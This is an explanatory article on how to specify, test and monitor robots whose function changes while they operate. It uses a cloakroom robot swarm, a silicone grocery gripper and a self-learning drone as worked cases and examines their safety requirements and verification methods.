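# Monitoring, testing and regulating robots whose function changes in operation: swarms, soft robots and drones

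## How a robot's function can change while it works

Evolving functionality is the ability of a system to change what it does, or how it does it, after it has entered service. The term comes from work on autonomous systems, which are machines that act with little or no human supervision. Such changes complicate safety judgements, which rely heavily on tests, because a test describes the machine only as it was when tested. Three kinds of robot illustrate this problem. A robot swarm consists of many robots that act on local information, without central control. A soft robot has working parts made of compliant material such as silicone. A drone, or unmanned air vehicle, flies with no pilot on board, either under remote control or by itself.

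The University of Bristol studied swarms, soft robots and drones together as part of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, set up the programme as a central hub with six research groups, or nodes, for trust, resilience, security, verifiability, functionality, and governance and regulation. Bristol received a £3m grant for the functionality node. According to the university's October 2020 news release, *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots*, these machines were chosen because they adapt in fundamentally different ways, so the findings should apply widely. The TAS Functionality Node, which has since closed, asked how the ability to change alters the ethics, specification, verification and regulation of a system. Its farewell message gave as a key finding that this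 ability raises significant considerations for how people specify, design, verify and regulate such systems. That finding is close to the node's starting premise, and its worked cases are more useful.

### A swarm that runs a cloakroom

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a process for assuring the safety of a swarm's group behaviour, uses the example of a swarm of small robots that stores guests' jackets at an event and later returns them. The example covers events of 50 to 10,000 people, and the TAS Functionality Node studied it with Toshiba. The robots, called DOTS, are still used in research. They are 25 cm in diameter, have a top speed of 2 m/s and can carry up to 2 kg (*Enabling Urgency-aware Robot Swarm Intralogistics using Smart IoT Tags*, 2026). To retrieve an item, a robot roams at random until its cameras find a carrier, the small platform that holds the goods. It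 drives underneath, lifts the carrier and roams until it reaches the deposit area, avoiding walls and other robots (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, 2024).

Engineers call a swarm's behaviour emergent because it arises from the robots' interactions with each other and their surroundings, and no single robot's program specifies it. The swarm's function can therefore change even when the code does not. The simplest cause is a change in the number of robots. In AERoS, the user sets that number, and an operator who sends out extra robots on a busy evening is unlikely to consider this a modification of the system.

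It can amount to that. Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, distinguish tasks on which performance grows in step with the number of robots, tasks on which it levels off, and tasks on which it peaks and then falls. For a peak followed by a fall they borrow a formula from parallel computing:

$$C(n) = \frac{n}{1 + \alpha(n-1) + \beta n(n-1)}$$

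Here *n* is the number of robots, α measures how much they compete for shared resources, and β measures the overhead of coordinating them. Performance peaks at *n* = √((1−α)/β), where the derivative is zero. With the illustrative values α = 0.05 and β = 0.02, the peak is at about seven robots, and twenty robots achieve less than three do (2.1 against 2.5, where a single robot scores 1). In the team's simulations, robots vote on whether a floor is mostly black or mostly white. As the group grows, accuracy levels off if the robots cannot obstruct one another and eventually drops if they can.

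Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, simulated swarms of one to twenty robots that push scattered objects towards a goal, with 1,000 runs for each size. Performance was best at around six robots. With ten or more, some runs gathered the objects well and others jammed, even though the program and floor area were the same. In their simulated warehouse, where robots hang from rails, some runs reached full throughput within a certain range of traffic levels, while the rest collapsed to almost none. Averaging over runs hides this split, so a smooth performance curve makes large swarms look more reliable than they are. A short test may hide it too, since Kuckling and colleagues suspect that a swarm near the threshold for jamming can work well for a long time before it breaks down. They did not simulate a cloakroom, so the number of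 robots at which one would jam is unknown.

An operator will not always set the number of robots in a swarm. The membership of an open swarm changes during operation, and *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) ranks control over which robots may join, stay or be removed among the most important governance needs of such swarms.

### A soft gripper that picks groceries

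In an online grocer's warehouse, a robot picks eggs, strawberries and light bulbs out of storage crates and places them in delivery crates. *Soft Gripping* (Abeywickrama, Le and colleagues, 2023), co-written with an engineer from the online supermarket Ocado, describes a gripper for this job with two silicone fingers. Air inflates a row of chambers in each finger. A fabric layer stops the base from stretching, so the finger curls round the item as the top expands. The finger flattens again when the air escapes.

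Such a finger has no hinge whose angle a sensor could read. The TAS Functionality Node lists the difficulty of knowing a soft robot's exact configuration at any one time as an obstacle to verifying and monitoring it. The material also changes with use. In *What Happens When Pneu-Net Soft Robotic Actuators Get Fatigued?*, Libby, Somwanshi and colleagues (2022) inflated a silicone bending actuator in ten steps from 0 to 45 kilopascals, held each step for 16 seconds, and ran the sequence ten times. The error against their computer model rose from 4% on the first run to 20% on the tenth, after less than half an hour of inflation. At the three highest pressures, the actuator bent further than the model predicted and kept creeping instead of settling, which the team attributed to tiny fractures. At lower pressures it still behaved as it had when new. The team designed the actuator for wrist rehabilitation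 and bent it through very large angles. Picking up eggs is less demanding, so a gripper would probably wear more slowly.

The direction in which a robot's function drifts depends on its design and on the kind of damage. The artificial muscle in *Multi-Mode Pneumatic Artificial Muscles Driven by Hybrid Positive-Negative Pressure* (2026) performed steadily for 1,000 cycles, but by cycle 5,000 it contracted 10.9% less than at the start because inflation had torn the edge of an air channel. Elastomers can also stiffen as they degrade, according to *Project descriptions*, a web page by a researcher on the Bristol project.

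Two fingers from the same mould can also age differently. In *Magnetic Tactile-Driven Soft Actuator for Intelligent Grasping and Firmness Evaluation* (2025), researchers repeatedly inflated three actuators of the same design until the silicone ruptured or came apart. They failed after 383, 409 and 531 cycles, so the last lasted nearly 40% longer than the first. The researchers suggested possible reasons, such as small differences in bonding and wall thickness, but could not confirm them.

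### A drone that learns to fly

A neural network can control the flight of a small drone that inspects bridges or delivers parcels in gusty city air. It takes in the drone's position, speed and attitude and outputs commands for thrust and rotation. Engineers train most of these controllers in simulation and freeze them before flight. A controller frozen after training is called a learned system, while a learning system keeps updating in service. The TAS Functionality Node warns that learned flight controllers may behave unpredictably in situations outside their training, and adds that a drone that learns in operation raises questions of responsibility and liability.

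Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* that a fixed controller cannot correct the errors caused by worn hardware, a draining battery and complex airflow, so they let theirs keep learning. Their four-rotor drone flies a course while a computer records the flight. The computer compares the flight with a simple physical model and trains a small network to predict the difference. It then improves the controller in a simulation that uses the corrected model and starts from the drone's latest real state. If the drone is following its course closely enough, the computer also shortens the time allowed for the course. One round of learning takes about nine seconds.

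Within about 100 seconds of flight, the drone's top speed on a straight shuttle course rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the drone would have hit an obstacle with about thirteen times as much energy at the end as at the start. The learning ran on a workstation on the ground, and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, neither of which would be available to a drone over a city street.

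Onboard adaptation does exist in a narrower form. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a test that added 35% to a drone's mass. The drone adjusted 100 numbers, about 1% of the weights in the network that predicts its motion, and climbed back to its set height within about seven seconds. Without the adjustment, it stayed too low.

### Four kinds of change

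The changes in these cases have different causes, which need different handling. In designed adaptation, the builder sets the range of possible changes in advance. In *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, an algorithm retunes a flight controller to new wind over about ten seconds, but the controller's structure and the list of adjustable numbers stay as the designer wrote them. Learning goes further, because experience in service produces behaviour that nobody had worked out beforehand. The boundary is blurred because a drone that adjusts 100 weights is learning, but within a range of settings small enough that a tester might hope to map it.

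Degradation is unwanted change caused by wear, ageing or damage. In a change of surroundings or use, the robot stays the same but its environment or the demands on it change, such as a heavier parcel, a new type of crate or twice as many guests. The growth of a swarm is a change of this kind, since each robot keeps the same hardware and program. Emergence explains why such a small change in use can have a large effect on the whole swarm.

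The kinds of change also interact. Ren and colleagues clipped the tips of their drone's propellers and hung a 60 g weight on its 192 g frame. Tracking error rose sharply, then fell after a single round of learning. Such learning helps the drone fly but makes inspection harder, because damage shows less in the flight path when the drone compensates for it.

### What the V-model takes for granted

Engineers have a standard process for developing systems like these, called the V-model. On the left arm of the V, they write requirements, turn them into a design and build it. On the right arm, they test the parts and then the whole system against those requirements and that design. Testing then ends and the product goes into service. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) observe in their research roadmap, *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, that existing industry standards rest on this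 model, explicitly or implicitly, and that most conventional processes assume that requirements are fixed and can be stated completely and precisely before the system goes into operation.

Testing in this scheme covers both verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks that it serves its purpose in the real world. In the cloakroom, verification would establish that no robot enters the forbidden zone in front of the fire exit, and validation would establish that guests get their jackets back. A swarm could pass verification but fail validation if it kept clear of the exit but did not return all the jackets.

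Applying test results to a machine in service also assumes that it is still the machine that passed the tests and that it works under conditions the tests covered. With a conventional machine, this assumption is so natural that few people would think to write it down. Learning and degradation change the machine, and a change of surroundings or use takes it outside the tested conditions. Designed adaptation need not do either if the testers covered the whole range of settings, but that range can be large.

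The V-model can accommodate slow wear at a known rate, because inspection and maintenance have long dealt with it, and some soft grippers may wear this way. But Libby's actuator went from 4% to 20% error in under half an hour, and Ren's drone more than tripled its speed in under two minutes, which is too fast for any ordinary inspection schedule. Maintenance also aims to restore a machine to its original specification, whereas, according to the roadmap, requirements, surroundings and users' trust are all expected to shift over an autonomous system's life. Abeywickrama and colleagues conclude that assurance has to continue after the design stage and allow continuous certification while the system runs.

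Simulation has the same problem. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a machine's behaviour in simulation and its physical behaviour. There is always some gap. For example, the simpler of the two cloakroom simulators gave its robots perfect object recognition and made carriers vanish on delivery. If the robot changes, the gap changes too, because a model fitted to the new machine becomes less accurate as the machine is used. Libby's error figure measures such a gap, between a computer model and a piece of silicone, and it grew fivefold with use.

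People's trust in a system can differ from its trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that trust. The gripper in *Soft Gripping* is an example. Its silicone contains 30% recycled granules, which may win public goodwill, but Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that recycled material may degrade faster, causing the gripper to drop or damage more food. Users can also reject a safe machine because its behaviour has changed. Jonathan Ives, an ethicist on the Bristol team, asked in the University of Bristol release: "How can we come to trust a system that is unpredictable by design?" One workable answer is to let the system vary only within stated bounds that someone keeps checking.

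Anyone who has to back up that reply needs to start with requirements that define which changes are acceptable, and a design that lets people check them. Testing before release comes next, with different methods for a swarm, an ageing gripper and a learning drone. Once the robot is in service, its operators need ways to detect a change of function, find faulty robots in a swarm and switch to a safe controller. After a change, somebody has to decide whether the old test evidence is still valid. The work also includes getting official approval and meeting the maker's duties under product law for a robot that changes after sale.

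## Writing requirements for a robot that will change

A requirement states what a system must do or must never do. Engineers usually write it with the word "shall", as in "the robot shall stay out of the fire exit zone", and testers later check the machine against it. Requirements are hard to write for a robot that changes. If a requirement describes the robot's present behaviour exactly, a harmless change later counts as a fault, but if it is too loose, harmful changes pass the test. The University of Bristol team therefore looked for requirements that let some properties of a system change while still defining what it has to do.

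Such a set needs requirements of different strictness. A fixed safety limit, such as a top speed near guests, always applies. A permitted change is a variation allowed in advance, within stated bounds. For example, the cloakroom robots may take any route, and a drone may retune itself to the wind. Engineers also have to decide how much worse a robot may perform once some of its parts fail (graceful degradation) and set the minimum acceptable performance.

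### Deciding what may vary

In *RELAX*, Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues designed a requirements language for software that adapts to its surroundings. For each "shall" statement, the engineer asks when the system might fail to meet it and whether that failure would be acceptable. If not, the statement stays as it is. Otherwise the engineer may loosen it with a phrase such as "as early as possible" or "as close as possible to". In one example, an office system must copy a worker's contacts between her devices every 30 minutes. The loosened version requires only that the intervals be as close to 30 minutes as possible, so a network failure no longer puts the system in breach.

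The engineer could instead list every acceptable alternative. Whittle and colleagues object that such a list covers only the adaptations somebody foresaw, which is a serious problem for a drone whose builder cannot know what it will learn.

When engineers loosen a requirement in RELAX, they also name the features of the surroundings that matter, the quantities that the system can measure, and the way to work out the features from the measurements. This last step is difficult for the soft gripper because the feature that matters is the shape of the finger, the quantity the system can easily measure is air pressure, and the relation between the two drifts as the silicone ages.

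The phrase "as possible" sets no lower limit. According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), designers can therefore interpret the requirement arbitrarily, and the people who wanted the system may dislike their choice. This objection does not apply to requirements that stay fixed, but it is a good reason to give every loosened requirement an outer bound. For example, "The swarm shall return each jacket as early as possible, and in any case within ten minutes" leaves room for adaptation and gives testers a time limit to check.

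Adaptation also takes time, and the robot has to be safe throughout. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) maintains that the required properties must hold before, during and after an adaptation. It separates requirements on the system that does the work from requirements on the process that changes it, such as how long that process takes to reach the desired state. The drone that took about seven seconds to climb back to its set height under extra weight needs both. During those seconds it would breach a requirement that fixes only its height, but a requirement that exempts periods of adaptation would allow it to sink to the ground. The writer therefore has to state how far the drone may sink and for how long.

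An engineer can find where a requirement needs such room by going through the sources of change listed in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026): limits in the robot's knowledge, perception, actuation and capabilities; the definition of its mission; and the environment.

### When the specification falls out of date

Even carefully written requirements may become outdated while a robot is still in use. The roadmap *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, which came out of a September 2021 workshop, lists evolving functionality among ten open challenges. Abeywickrama and colleagues say that existing standards make no allowance for such change, and that this prevents the use of promising machines such as swarms and drones with learned controllers.

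The specification also has to change as people's wishes, the surroundings and trust in the machine shift. If guests dislike robots passing behind them, for instance, the operator may have to forbid it even though it is safe. A change made for good technical reasons can also reduce trust. Whoever approves a new version needs to know what it changes in practice, and comparing the two texts is a poor way to find out. If an operator raises the robots' speed limit near guests from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s, for example, only one number in the document changes, but a guest three metres away has six seconds to react to an approaching robot instead of twelve.

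Specifications are also incomplete. In the roadmap's example, a warehouse robot must never hit a wall. Software that builds controllers automatically reports that no controller can meet this requirement, because nothing rules out a wall that moves and hits the robot. The problem becomes solvable once the engineer adds that walls stand still, an assumption a human reader would have made without noticing. Some gaps are harmless, since every useful description leaves out detail, and a rough specification early in a project lets engineers learn about the system with little effort. But when engineers want to prove a property, a gap can produce a false alarm or hide a real fault. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest partial models, in which engineers mark the parts they have left open, as one remedy that needs more research.

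A simpler remedy is to write the assumptions down. Cheng and colleagues describe an "assume/guarantee" form, in which the system guarantees a certain result if certain conditions hold. For a robot that will change, these conditions are also the things to monitor in service, because the guarantee lapses when any of them stops being true.

### From AMLAS to AERoS

AERoS, the assurance process for swarms, is based on a method for machine learning called AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a safety case for a learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. AMLAS has six stages, in which engineers define the scope, write safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At each stage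 they fill in a template for part of the argument, and they may have to return to an earlier stage if the results are bad.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the method for a driverless car's stop-sign detector. The detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. The engineers translate this into a minimum score for the model of 0.90 on a standard measure that combines finding, classifying and locating objects. They then require the model to score at least that across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness and obstruction.

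AMLAS mainly covers models that engineers train on labelled examples before release, so a component that keeps learning in service falls outside its main scope. It also assumes that the acceptable level of risk has already been set. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving that level from an existing system's performance, from standards or from the views of experts and users. For a new kind of machine, such as a cloakroom swarm, there may be no existing system or standard to use.

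In AERoS, Abeywickrama and colleagues kept the six stages but put emergence in the place of learning as the source of complexity:

1. Engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and its intended group behaviour, and identify hazards such as robots blocking a critical path. One robot's failure can spread through its neighbours, so they write the resulting safety requirements for the swarm as a whole.
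2. They turn these into measurable limits on performance, adaptability, human safety and the environment. For the first three they consider operation without faults, graceful degradation and the worst case.
3. They define the data. A swarm need not have a training set, so this stage covers what each robot can know and which conditions the tests must include. A cloakroom robot may store at most 2 GB and exchange data only within 5 metres. A box counts as delivered only when all four feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it.
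4. They choose rules for the individual robots that should produce the group behaviour. The rules may imitate nature, come from a designer or evolve in a computer, and the engineers log how each requirement shaped them.
5. They verify the behaviour against the limits from the second stage, by simulation, physical trials or mathematical analysis.
6. They install the behaviour on real robots, record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, and run trials in which someone can shut down the whole swarm.

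The completed templates form the swarm's safety case. But the stages end at deployment and don't cover the months of service that follow. AERoS also excludes robots that learn individually, for which Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest adding AMLAS. They had not yet worked one example through the entire process.

### The cloakroom's limits

The cloakroom requirements are the most detailed part of AERoS. The table lists the three hazards for which they include limits both with and without faults. A collision is high-impact if it occurs above 0.5 m/s, and a robot counts as stationary after more than ten seconds without moving.

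| | No faults | 10% of robots lose all communication | Half the wheel motors fail in 50% of robots | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact collisions in a day | under 1 | under 0.1% more | under 0.1% more | under 2 |
| Robots stationary outside the delivery site | under 10% | under 10% more | under 10% more | under 20% |
| Encounters with people in 1,000 seconds | under 10 | under 10% more | under 10% more | under 20 |

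The last column is partly interpretation, because Abeywickrama and colleagues do not label each requirement by category or attach any condition to the 20% figure. Read literally, the 20% limit is redundant, since any swarm that stays below 10% also stays below 20%. A requirement for degraded operation has to specify the faults under which it applies.

The effect of the percentage limits also depends on the size of the swarm. With ten robots or fewer, a single stationary robot breaks the 10% limit, although another requirement lets a robot pause for up to 100 seconds. With a hundred robots, nine may stand still at once, even if all nine are in front of the fire exit. Blocked paths were among the hazards that motivated the requirements, so a safer version would forbid any robot to stop in an escape route, whatever the swarm's size.

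Fixed limits protect the attendees. Robots must travel at less than 0.25 m/s within 3 metres of an attendee and less than 0.5 m/s within 2 metres of a trained worker. Another requirement limits the force of a collision by keeping each robot under 3 kg and its acceleration under 4 m/s². Multiplying those two limits gives 12 newtons, but this is the force that speeds the robot up, whereas the force of an impact depends on the robot's speed and how abruptly it stops. If a 3 kg robot stops within one centimetre, the average force is about 600 newtons from its top speed of 2 m/s and about 9 newtons from 0.25 m/s, so the attendees' safety depends on the speed limit.

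A safety limit can be too strict for the robots to do their job. Under this one, robots across the whole swarm may come within 2 metres of a person fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds. If each guest met a robot at that distance to collect a jacket, the swarm could serve about 32 guests an hour, but AERoS envisages events of up to 10,000 people. The limit would have to rise with the size of the event, or guests would have to collect their jackets at a counter.

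The requirements for the surroundings determine how far an operator may change the use of the swarm. They allow slopes of up to 20 degrees, steps of up to half a centimetre, dry floors and a density of up to four objects per square metre, counting both robots and boxes. The density limit restricts how many extra robots the operator can add on a busy evening, and it has to be based on tests of the density at which the swarm jams.

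### A gripper that may wear, up to a point

The grocery gripper can damage food more easily than it can hurt people, so its safety requirements concern the item it holds. For a hard but fragile item, such as an egg or a light bulb, the force must not exceed 2 newtons. For strawberries and raspberries, the limits are 1 newton and a fingertip displacement of 1 millimetre. Abeywickrama and colleagues also set the air pressure at 3 to 4 psi (about 21 to 28 kilopascals). This is well below the pressures at which Libby's silicone actuator went out of shape, but the two devices differ too much for a direct comparison.

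The requirements also allow for wear. The gripper must grasp, carry and place items with a repeatability of at least 95%, and drops may increase by at most 5% over 100 hours of operation. A separate requirement sets the same 5% limit for damage. A new gripper has room for extra drops only if its repeatability starts above 95%, because at exactly 95% any extra drop would breach the first requirement.

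The 5% could mean a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If a new gripper drops 20 items in every thousand, a relative rise of 5% brings that to 21, and a rise of five percentage points brings it to 70. The choice determines how worn a gripper may be while still in use and how many trial picks a tester needs. The requirements also do not cover what happens after 100 hours. If the same relative allowance applied to each further 100 hours, drops could rise by 63% after 1,000 hours. A better version would add a limit for the whole working life, such as "never more than 30 drops per thousand picks", at which the operator replaces the fingers.

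The force limit needs different treatment because it must stay the same as the fingers age. The current wording is that the actuator "shall be inflated until the gripping force does not exceed 2 N", a condition already met before inflation starts. The intention is surely that inflation should stop before the force exceeds 2 N. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose to verify this with a functional test. But a test on new fingers is weak evidence about fingers that bend differently after weeks of use, so the requirement should also state how often to repeat the test or that the gripper needs a force sensor.

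### A drone outside its training

There is no equivalent of either list for the drone. The roadmap raises the question of how to specify what a drone should do in situations its training did not cover, but does not answer it. Such situations are likely in city flight, where winds change and other drones are in the air.

A partial answer is to list the conditions under which the drone must perform well, as AMLAS does for the stop-sign detector, and to require something much simpler outside them. With invented numbers, such a requirement might read: "While the wind is below 8 m/s and the load below 300 g, the drone shall stay within half a metre of its planned path. If the wind or the load exceeds its limit, the drone shall slow to 1 m/s within two seconds and begin its approved landing routine."

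This works only for conditions that somebody thought to list and that the drone can measure. Ice on the propellers may be neither listed nor measurable. The right response also depends on where the drone is, since landing at once is sensible over a field but dangerous over a motorway. A drone in trouble may also be unable to carry out the simple response.

What counts as "beyond its training" changes for a drone that keeps learning. The drone that Ren and colleagues flew had no experience of flying at 7 m/s at the start, but it had gained that experience 100 seconds later, before any tester had examined it at that speed. The requirements should therefore refer to the drone's operating envelope, meaning the conditions and behaviour within which the maker claims that it is safe. Learning may then improve the flying inside the envelope, but only new evidence may extend the envelope. A fixed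 top speed would have prevented that drone's rise to 7.3 m/s while letting it continue learning to fly more accurately.

### A collision limit that no test could confirm

A requirement is verifiable if a person or a tool can check whether the system meets it. Abeywickrama and colleagues use the gripper to show how to make a vague requirement verifiable. "The fingers shall curve when inflated" can be checked once it specifies a curve within 2% of a 10 cm radius. But adding a number is not always enough, as the cloakroom's collision requirement shows.

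When 10% of the robots lose all communication, high-impact collisions may rise by less than 0.1%. Suppose that the healthy swarm has one such collision a day, the most that the requirements could tolerate. At the limit, the faulty swarm has 1.001. If collisions are independent and occur at a steady average rate, the number of days needed to tell the two rates apart is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)^2}$$

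where λ₁ and λ₂ are the daily rates. The two *z* values set the risk of error. They are 1.96 for a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist (a two-sided test) and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting one that does. This gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 2.001}{0.001^2} \approx 15.7 \text{ million days}$$

The healthy swarm and the faulty swarm would each have to run for that long, about 43,000 years. A safer swarm, with one collision every ten days, would need ten times as long because there would be fewer collisions to count. Simulation runs faster than real time, but it would help only if its collision rate matched the real one to much better than 0.1%. Also, if "under 1 collision in a day" means that every day must pass without a collision, the starting figure is zero, and a percentage rise from zero is undefined.

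The requirement can be fixed by replacing the percentage with an absolute ceiling and stating the averaging period and the confidence required. For example, it could read, "With all communication lost in 10% of its robots, the swarm shall average fewer than one high-impact collision per ten days of operation, at 95% confidence." Thirty days of testing without a collision would satisfy this, under the same assumptions as before. AERoS already has such a ceiling, fewer than two collisions in a day of faulty operation, but doesn't state a confidence level.

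If the comparison between healthy and faulty swarms matters in its own right, the requirement should specify a rise in collisions large enough to matter. Detecting a rise from one collision a day to two takes about 24 days for each swarm. Detecting a 10% rise takes about 1,650 days, which is still too long for a physical trial. Engineers can shorten the trial by counting more frequent events, such as near misses in which two robots pass within a few centimetres at speed. With 100 of these a day, they could detect a 10% rise in about 17 days, but they would first have to establish that near misses rise and fall with collisions. All these times are underestimates if collisions come in clusters, as they probably do when a swarm jams.

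### How the teams checked their own requirements

Requirements need validation too, since a robot can meet all of them and still be dangerous if the limits they set are wrong. Paterson and colleagues name two common methods: having experts review the requirements, and simulating a system that obeys them to see whether the outcome is safe.

Abeywickrama and colleagues used both for the cloakroom. One expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the list, and the team then checked it in a three-dimensional simulation of its laboratory, which measures 4 by 4 metres. They do not report how many runs they made, but no practical number could have confirmed the 0.1% collision limits. Simulation is also better at showing whether a swarm can keep to a limit than whether the limit is strict enough. Trials with people are needed to find out whether guests feel safe with a robot approaching at 0.25 m/s,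 and results from such a small laboratory are weak evidence about a crowd of thousands.

The team left one requirement out of the simulation, that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that transmit their location to the robots. The speed limits near people depend heavily on this requirement, because a robot must detect that someone is within 3 metres, and identify that person as a guest or a trained worker, before it can apply the right limit. Its cameras might detect a person, but the requirement has not yet been tested with a guest who hands in a jacket with the device still in the pocket.

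For the gripper, the team consulted more widely, bringing in requirements engineers, soft-robot developers, industrial users, ethicists and sociologists. They assigned a verification method to nearly every engineering requirement but reported no verification results. Several thresholds come from experiments on other devices. The 2-newton limit, for example, comes from work on a gripper with three fingers and some rigid parts, whereas theirs has two silicone fingers. The same total force presses differently on an egg when it comes from two soft fingers rather than three stiffer ones, so the limit remains a starting value until someone tests it with their gripper and real eggs.

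## Designing the robot so that its changes can be checked

A limit on a robot's behaviour is of little use if nobody can tell whether the robot keeps to it. The soft gripper must not press on an egg with more than 2 newtons, but the operator cannot know when its ageing fingers exceed that limit unless something measures the force. Designers can avoid this problem by making the robot verifiable, which means that people or tools can easily check it against its specification. Abeywickrama and colleagues want designers of soft grippers to make verifiability a main objective from the start. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that confidence in software depends on how strongly engineers can verify it.

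If a robot will change in service, its designers can limit the part that may change, keep that part readable and fit the sensors that monitoring will need. They can also record each version so that the robot can return to an earlier one, and build the robot so that its physical properties limit the harm it can do. Most of these choices reduce performance somewhat.

### A swarm that evolves its own program

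*Trustworthy Swarms* (Wilson, Chance and colleagues, 2023), a review, connects trust in a swarm with technical properties such as robustness and adaptability, and with how people understand, monitor and control it. Adaptability can conflict with people's understanding when a swarm adapts by writing its own program. In artificial evolution, a computer generates random controllers, tests them in simulation, keeps the best and recombines them. People usually can't follow how the resulting controllers work. In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019) instead evolved controllers in the form of behaviour trees, which people can read.

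A behaviour tree is a program arranged in branches. At regular intervals (every tenth of a second in these robots), a signal called a tick enters at the root and travels towards the tips, which either check a condition in the surroundings ("is an obstacle close?") or perform an action ("turn away"). Each tip returns "success", "failure" or, if an action takes time, "running". Two kinds of junction direct the tick through their branches from left to right: a sequence stops at the first branch that does not succeed, and a selection stops at the first that does not fail. For example, a cloakroom robot's tree could be a selection with three branches: turn away from a close obstacle, lift a carrier if underneath one, or roam. The tick reaches the second branch only if the first fails, so a reader can see that this robot will never start to lift a carrier while an obstacle is close.

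Jones and colleagues had nine small robots push a frisbee towards one wall of a 2 by 1.5 metre arena. Each robot had a graphics processor and a population of 256 candidate trees. For each tree, the processor simulated 60 seconds of the whole swarm's behaviour and scored how fast the frisbee moved in the right direction. It kept the best 64 trees and replaced some of the others with new random trees or mutated crosses between good ones. Each round took about 12 seconds. The robots also sent each other their best trees, and every two minutes each robot switched to the best one it had. The evolution needed no outside computer, but an outside tracking system supplied the robots' compass readings and the positions of their neighbours.

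In 20 runs of 16 minutes each, the frisbee's average speed towards the wall rose from almost zero to 8.5% of a robot's top speed, or about 1 cm/s. The simulated swarms averaged 21%. In four runs, the frisbee moved away from the wall over the last two minutes. The team found a statistically significant difference between simulation and reality in only two runs and attributed the differences in the other runs to sampling error. But the real swarm did worse than its simulation in 19 of the 20 runs, which is very unlikely to be chance. A swarm that evolves in service therefore needs a way to measure its real results before it keeps a new tree.

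The team then examined a tree that controlled seven of the nine robots in the run with the highest simulated score. Software reduced the tree from 134 nodes to nine by removing parts that did not affect the robot's behaviour, and the team could then describe the program in words. If the frisbee is not straight ahead, the robot drives in an anticlockwise arc until it sees the frisbee, then steers towards it. Once the frisbee is straight ahead, the robot drives forward if it is facing the target wall and holds back if it is facing the other way.

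A single robot running the tree often pushes the frisbee in a circle, but two robots keep each other on course. The team learned this from simulation rather than from reading the tree. A cloakroom engineer would also need simulation to learn how robots behave when many of them follow readable rules. Still, understanding the tree allowed the team to adjust four of its numbers by hand, which raised the swarm's simulated score from 0.27 to 0.30. The team did not report testing the adjusted tree on real robots. It also did not report comparing behaviour trees with a less readable kind of controller, so the experiment does not show whether readability reduces performance.

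Reading the trees also takes time. Nine robots that each load seven trees in 16 minutes produce up to 63 trees for a person to check. The checker can read them after an accident, and Alan Winfield, one of the researchers, stressed in a University of Bristol news item that transparency is valuable when a bad decision causes harm. If the checker has to approve each tree before it takes control, the swarm adapts much more slowly. In *Evolving Behaviour Trees for Supervisory Control of Robot Swarms*, Hogg, Harvey and colleagues instead evolve readable strategies for supervising a swarm, and engineers can test these strategies thoroughly.

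Each frisbee robot's program had a fixed branch above the evolved tree, which evolution could not alter. It turned the robot away from obstacles, because the simulator modelled collisions badly. A designer of cloakroom robots could put a limit on their speed near guests in the same place, so that no evolved tree could override it. However, such a branch controls each robot separately, and nine robots that all avoid collisions can still block a fire exit. Evolved behaviour may also come to depend on the fixed part. The two robots that kept the frisbee on course did so partly because collision avoidance held them apart. If an engineer later increased the clearance between robots, these two might push the frisbee less well, so even a change to the fixed part is a reason to retest the whole swarm.

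### Whether softness makes a robot safe

Physical limits can protect people even when software fails. Many roboticists regard soft robots as "intrinsically safe" for this reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues write in *Perceived Safety Assessment of Interactive Motions in Human–Soft Robot Interaction* that people have claimed soft robots are safe for more than a decade. *A Survey on Soft Robot Adaptability* (2025) still lists "enhanced safety" as an inherent advantage.

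In *On Intrinsic Safety of Soft Robots*, Abidi and Cianchetti (2017) consider it generally true that soft robots are intrinsically safe. Soft material deforms on contact, spreading the force over a larger area and absorbing some of the energy. Soft robots are also usually light. A continuously bending arm has none of the poses in which a rigid arm can exert very large crushing forces.

But they call the claim potentially misleading. Soft materials tear easily, and a torn actuator can suddenly release its compressed air and the energy stored in its stretched walls. Pneumatic actuators normally run at about 2 bar, though some reach 8 to 10. At 8 bar, air escaping through a hole half a millimetre wide exerts a force of about 0.16 N, which cannot break a bone but can injure an eye. The grocery gripper runs below 0.3 bar, where the force through the same hole is about 0.005 N, so a burst finger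 is a minor danger to people.

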